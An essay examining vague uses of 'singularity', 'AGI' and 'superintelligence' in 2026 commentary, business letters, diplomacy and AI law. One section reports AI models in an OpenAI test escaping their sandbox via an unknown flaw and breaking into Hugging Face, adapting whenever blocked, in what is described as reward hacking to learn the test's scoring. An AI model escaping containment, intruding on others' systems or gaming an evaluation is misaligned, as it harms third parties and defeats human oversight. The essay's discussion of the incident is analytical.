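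When Altman said "we are now, like, in the singularity" without defining the term, reporters had to supply their own definitions, so four articles attributed four different claims to him. Quiroz-Gutierrez took him to mean AI that surpasses humans. The Week explained the singularity as the point where people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself, and Live Science as a threshold beyond which people cannot predict AI's advance. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* described it as the moment when AI becomes better than humans at "generating results". That description is broad enough to cover a pocket calculator, which computes square roots better than most people.

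Commentators have also blurred the line between the singularity and AGI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that AGI had been achieved. Shivam counts this as one of four declarations about the singularity, despite explaining in the same article that AGI is usually thought to come first. The Week lists Huang among the sceptics because he had dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Huang can consistently claim that AGI has arrived and doubt the singularity only because the two terms mean different things.

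### Claims that nothing could refute

In his essay, Altman observed that people are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph and soon start asking when it will write a beautiful novel. "This is how the singularity goes," he wrote, "wonders become routine". He may be right about how people react, but if both amazement and boredom are signs of the singularity, no public reaction could be evidence against it. Similarly, Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the singularity is gradual, as Altman describes it, people could treat each new AI ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

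He also predicted that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, but would be wildly different from any earlier time in other "still-very-important" ways. Almost any decade would fit both predictions. He also made forecasts that people can check, including that 2026 would bring systems able to work out new insights and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. Results in mathematics in 2026 support the first forecast fairly well. But that forecast was about what AI could do, and it would have been just as accurate if he had never mentioned a singularity.

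Stripe's founders protected themselves in another way, by deciding to treat 1 January as the beginning of the singularity. That decision can't be proved false, so critics can only ask whether it is useful and whether the trends behind it are real. Hassabis's remark can't be checked yet either, because he was predicting what people will think when they look back.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that AI companies avoid this problem by claiming that their models will work it out. He calls this idea, known as recursive self-improvement, "a rhetorical crutch". Used that way, it does make a forecast hard to attack, because a believer can answer every technical obstacle by saying that a better AI will remove it. But recursive self-improvement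 can be tested against evidence. METR could measure how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, and it might have found almost no speedup.

Critics can also take positions that no evidence could refute. If intelligence has no common scale, as Riemer and Peter argue, then no achievement by a machine could show that they were wrong to deny superintelligence. Marcus has made his position easier to test. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that an AGI should do as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, drafting legal briefs with no invented cases and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Judges may disagree about the screenplays, but it would be clear whether a system had passed or failed most of the tasks.

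### What the word is worth to a company

The Stripe letter was also a business document. Its main news was that Stripe was buying OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models, in its largest acquisition so far. The founders first tied the singularity to "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the number of new firms. A few pages later they wrote that "The singularity appears to be accelerating our core business" and reported that revenue had grown 41 per cent in a year. Near the end, they called staying private "a growing advantage as we venture into the vicissitudes of the singularity".

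By then, the founders were using the singularity as a reason not to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took their letter to suggest that any such sale was on indefinite hold, which matters to shareholders who can't easily sell. A rise in the number of new firms does not obviously justify the delay. The founders linked the two by saying that the world is "becoming harder to predict", which is closer to the idea of a prediction horizon than to the trend they began with. FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* objected to the letter's woolly ideas and tone of certainty. This criticism is a little harsh, because the founders called the term fuzzy in their first sentence about it, but it is fair to how they then used the term.

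The trends themselves seem to be real. Stripe told Kahn that from January the number of companies formed through one of its services had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year. But Kahn also reports an analysis of US census data which found that one-person firms had increased by 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms had stayed roughly flat. AI tools may be letting people start businesses without hiring anyone. That would be an important change in the economy, but few newspapers would have reported it if the founders had called it "a boom in one-person firms".

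AI companies can influence the evidence as well as the vocabulary. Shivam cites figures showing that the gaps between Anthropic's major models fell from 444 days to 186, then to 73, and averaged about 60 days during 2026. The shorter gaps may reflect faster progress, but they also depend on when companies choose to release a model and what they call it. If a company split each large improvement into three releases, the gaps would shrink to a third while progress stayed the same.

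Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues more broadly that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Such a story would help them win investment and political influence. A commercial motive is a reason to look for evidence that the company does not control, but people who profit from a claim may still be right. Crowcroft himself accepted that AI was slowly coming to do most of the work of improving AI.

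### One break-in as proof

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models found a previously unknown flaw, got out of their sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI first said the models were trying to steal the test answers. METR later concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the models, which changed tactics whenever something blocked them.

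Within days, the break-in became part of the argument about the singularity. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted beneath the headline that Altman had spoken days after the hack. Barrat treated the break-in as proof, while Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it made it easy to see why Altman might have a point. None of the remarks Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes from Altman mention the break-in.

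The incident is good evidence that a leading AI company could lose control of its models for a time. It also shows that the models could carry out a long attack and adapt when a step failed. It is not evidence of an intelligence explosion, because no machine designed a better machine. The models did not choose a new purpose either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, whom Shivam quotes, described their behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

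Sceptics blamed the same event on poor security. Riemer and Peter called it "a gross failure of security governance". They also warned against "anthropomorphic seduction", our tendency to imagine a mind behind fluent text, which they said made the hack "sound like an awakening". Crowcroft, who had helped to design a secure sandbox for confidential data in Britain's National Health Service, called it incompetence, since engineers have long known how to build one. Marcus thought ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack.

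People who called the break-in a mere configuration error are probably right that better security would have stopped it. But weak security explains only why there was a way out. The models still had to find it, and a language model from 2023 would almost certainly have stayed in the same sandbox. The break-in depended on both the weak security and the models' abilities, so calling it either an awakening or a configuration error leaves out part of the cause.

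### What a loose word is good for

There is also a case for tolerating the vagueness. In 1993 nobody could have written a useful operational definition of the singularity, because nobody knew what the machines would be like. If Vinge had waited for one, people would have started thinking about the problem much later. A loose term can also bring together people who would never agree on an exact definition.

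In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described how professional zoologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators worked together to build up a natural history museum in Berkeley. They had different aims and no shared theory, but they could all use the same specimens and maps for their own purposes. Star and Griesemer called these shared items boundary objects. "The singularity" may work in a similar way for engineers worried about self-improving software, economists interested in growth and members of the public who feel that everything is moving too fast.

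Clark's lecture is probably the best example from 2026. He used the word "singularity" to tell economists, bankers and policymakers to expect rapid change, and focused on how countries could share the benefits. Saying that AI will raise research productivity by an uncertain amount would have been more accurate, but might have been less likely to make them listen. He also invited argument by publishing the text under the subtitle "What do you think?"

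However, people can share a worry about AI without sharing the word "singularity". In July more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, in case automated AI research began to compound faster than institutions could follow. Clark put the number of employees at about 1,337. Their employers compete fiercely, and the signatories must have disagreed about a great deal, but they agreed on one development and one response. People could sign such a statement whether they think the singularity is a fantasy or think it began in January.

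A vague term therefore seems most useful at the start of a discussion, when people are finding out whether they share a concern. It becomes a hindrance when they have to decide what to do, because they need to specify when a rule applies.

### "Super intelligence" in official documents

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses a term nearly as loose as "singularity". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company can appoint an auditor without knowing whether any of its models is superintelligent, so the vague name does little harm here. It would matter much more in a binding law whose duties began only when a company had built a "super intelligence". Musk could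 say that those duties already applied, while LeCun could say that they might not apply for decades.

A few days before the accord, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI. The American government called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had accepted the term. According to Reuters, China said it valued the American use of the term, but in its statement it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

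Diplomats sometimes leave a name open on purpose so that talks can begin, and this may have been a sensible case. But the two names suggest different agendas. A dialogue about AI could cover military drones, face recognition or chatbots for children, while a dialogue about superintelligence, taken literally, would cover systems that most experts think do not exist yet. If an ordinary AI agent damaged a power grid, the two sides could disagree about whether the incident belonged in the talks, and both could cite the official name.

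### Defining AGI, or dropping it

People have been trying to fix the same problem with AGI for longer, with mixed results. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, explains that Huang was answering a question based on an unusual definition of AGI. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked when AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of a billion dollars. Huang said "I think it's now", and added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. In the same conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. The headlines left out Fridman's definition.

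OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The Information reported that a later contract with Microsoft instead defined it as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This test is easy to check, which is useful in a contract, but it has little to do with intelligence. A merely useful product that sold well could count as AGI when a brilliant machine given away for free did not. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, but the panel still needs a standard to apply.

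Researchers have proposed definitions of AGI based on psychology. Google DeepMind published a framework in March 2026 that lists ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social understanding. To count as AGI, a system would have to do at least as well as the median adult on all ten. An earlier framework by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others also has ten parts, but compares systems with a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on that scale in 2025.

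The two frameworks treat uneven ability differently. Suppose a system outperforms every human at nine faculties but learns from experience less well than the median adult. It fails DeepMind's test, yet its average score could be very high. DeepMind's rule is close to LeCun's way of judging AI by what it does badly, and it would stop anyone from declaring AGI because of one mathematical proof. But a system that failed the test because of poor social understanding might still automate AI research, so a government that waited for AGI in this sense could act too late.

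Others would rather drop the term. According to Kahn, some computer scientists avoid it because they think nobody can define or measure it. In a 2025 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urged researchers to stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field, partly because the word creates an illusion of agreement about the goal. Altman told Bloomberg early that year that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". At about the same time, he wrote that OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence. That word has all the difficulties of "AGI", and no human being can serve as an example of it.

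### Thresholds that a regulator can check

Some lawmakers have avoided these words by basing their rules on things they can count. Under the European Union's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A California law passed in 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar thresholds.

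Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each of which performs a million billion calculations a second. It would pass the European threshold after about 12 days and the Californian one after about 116. The company can work this out before it starts, and a regulator can check the sum afterwards, without either needing a theory of intelligence. A court can therefore apply these thresholds even though they are arbitrary.

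California's legislators also had to define the danger, and their law describes a catastrophic risk partly in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. People can agree on whether such an incident has happened even if they disagree on whether the machine responsible was intelligent.

These laws, however, measure what goes into a model rather than what it can do. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10^25, and in three years with 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both limits. California's heaviest duties also apply only above a revenue limit, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would escape them.

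Lawmakers anticipated some of these problems. The European Commission can change its threshold or add a smaller model to the list, and a developer can argue that a large model is not dangerous. California requires officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year. But none of these thresholds would show the change that worried the 1,100 researchers, because a company could automate most of its research with models that had already exceeded them all.

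A law could instead base its threshold on that change, for example by requiring extra safeguards once a company's pace of AI progress had doubled. This would be much closer to what people fear from an intelligence explosion, but much harder to measure. METR's results for Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis, so a company trying to avoid the rule could defend the lowest figure while a regulator trying to enforce it defended the highest.
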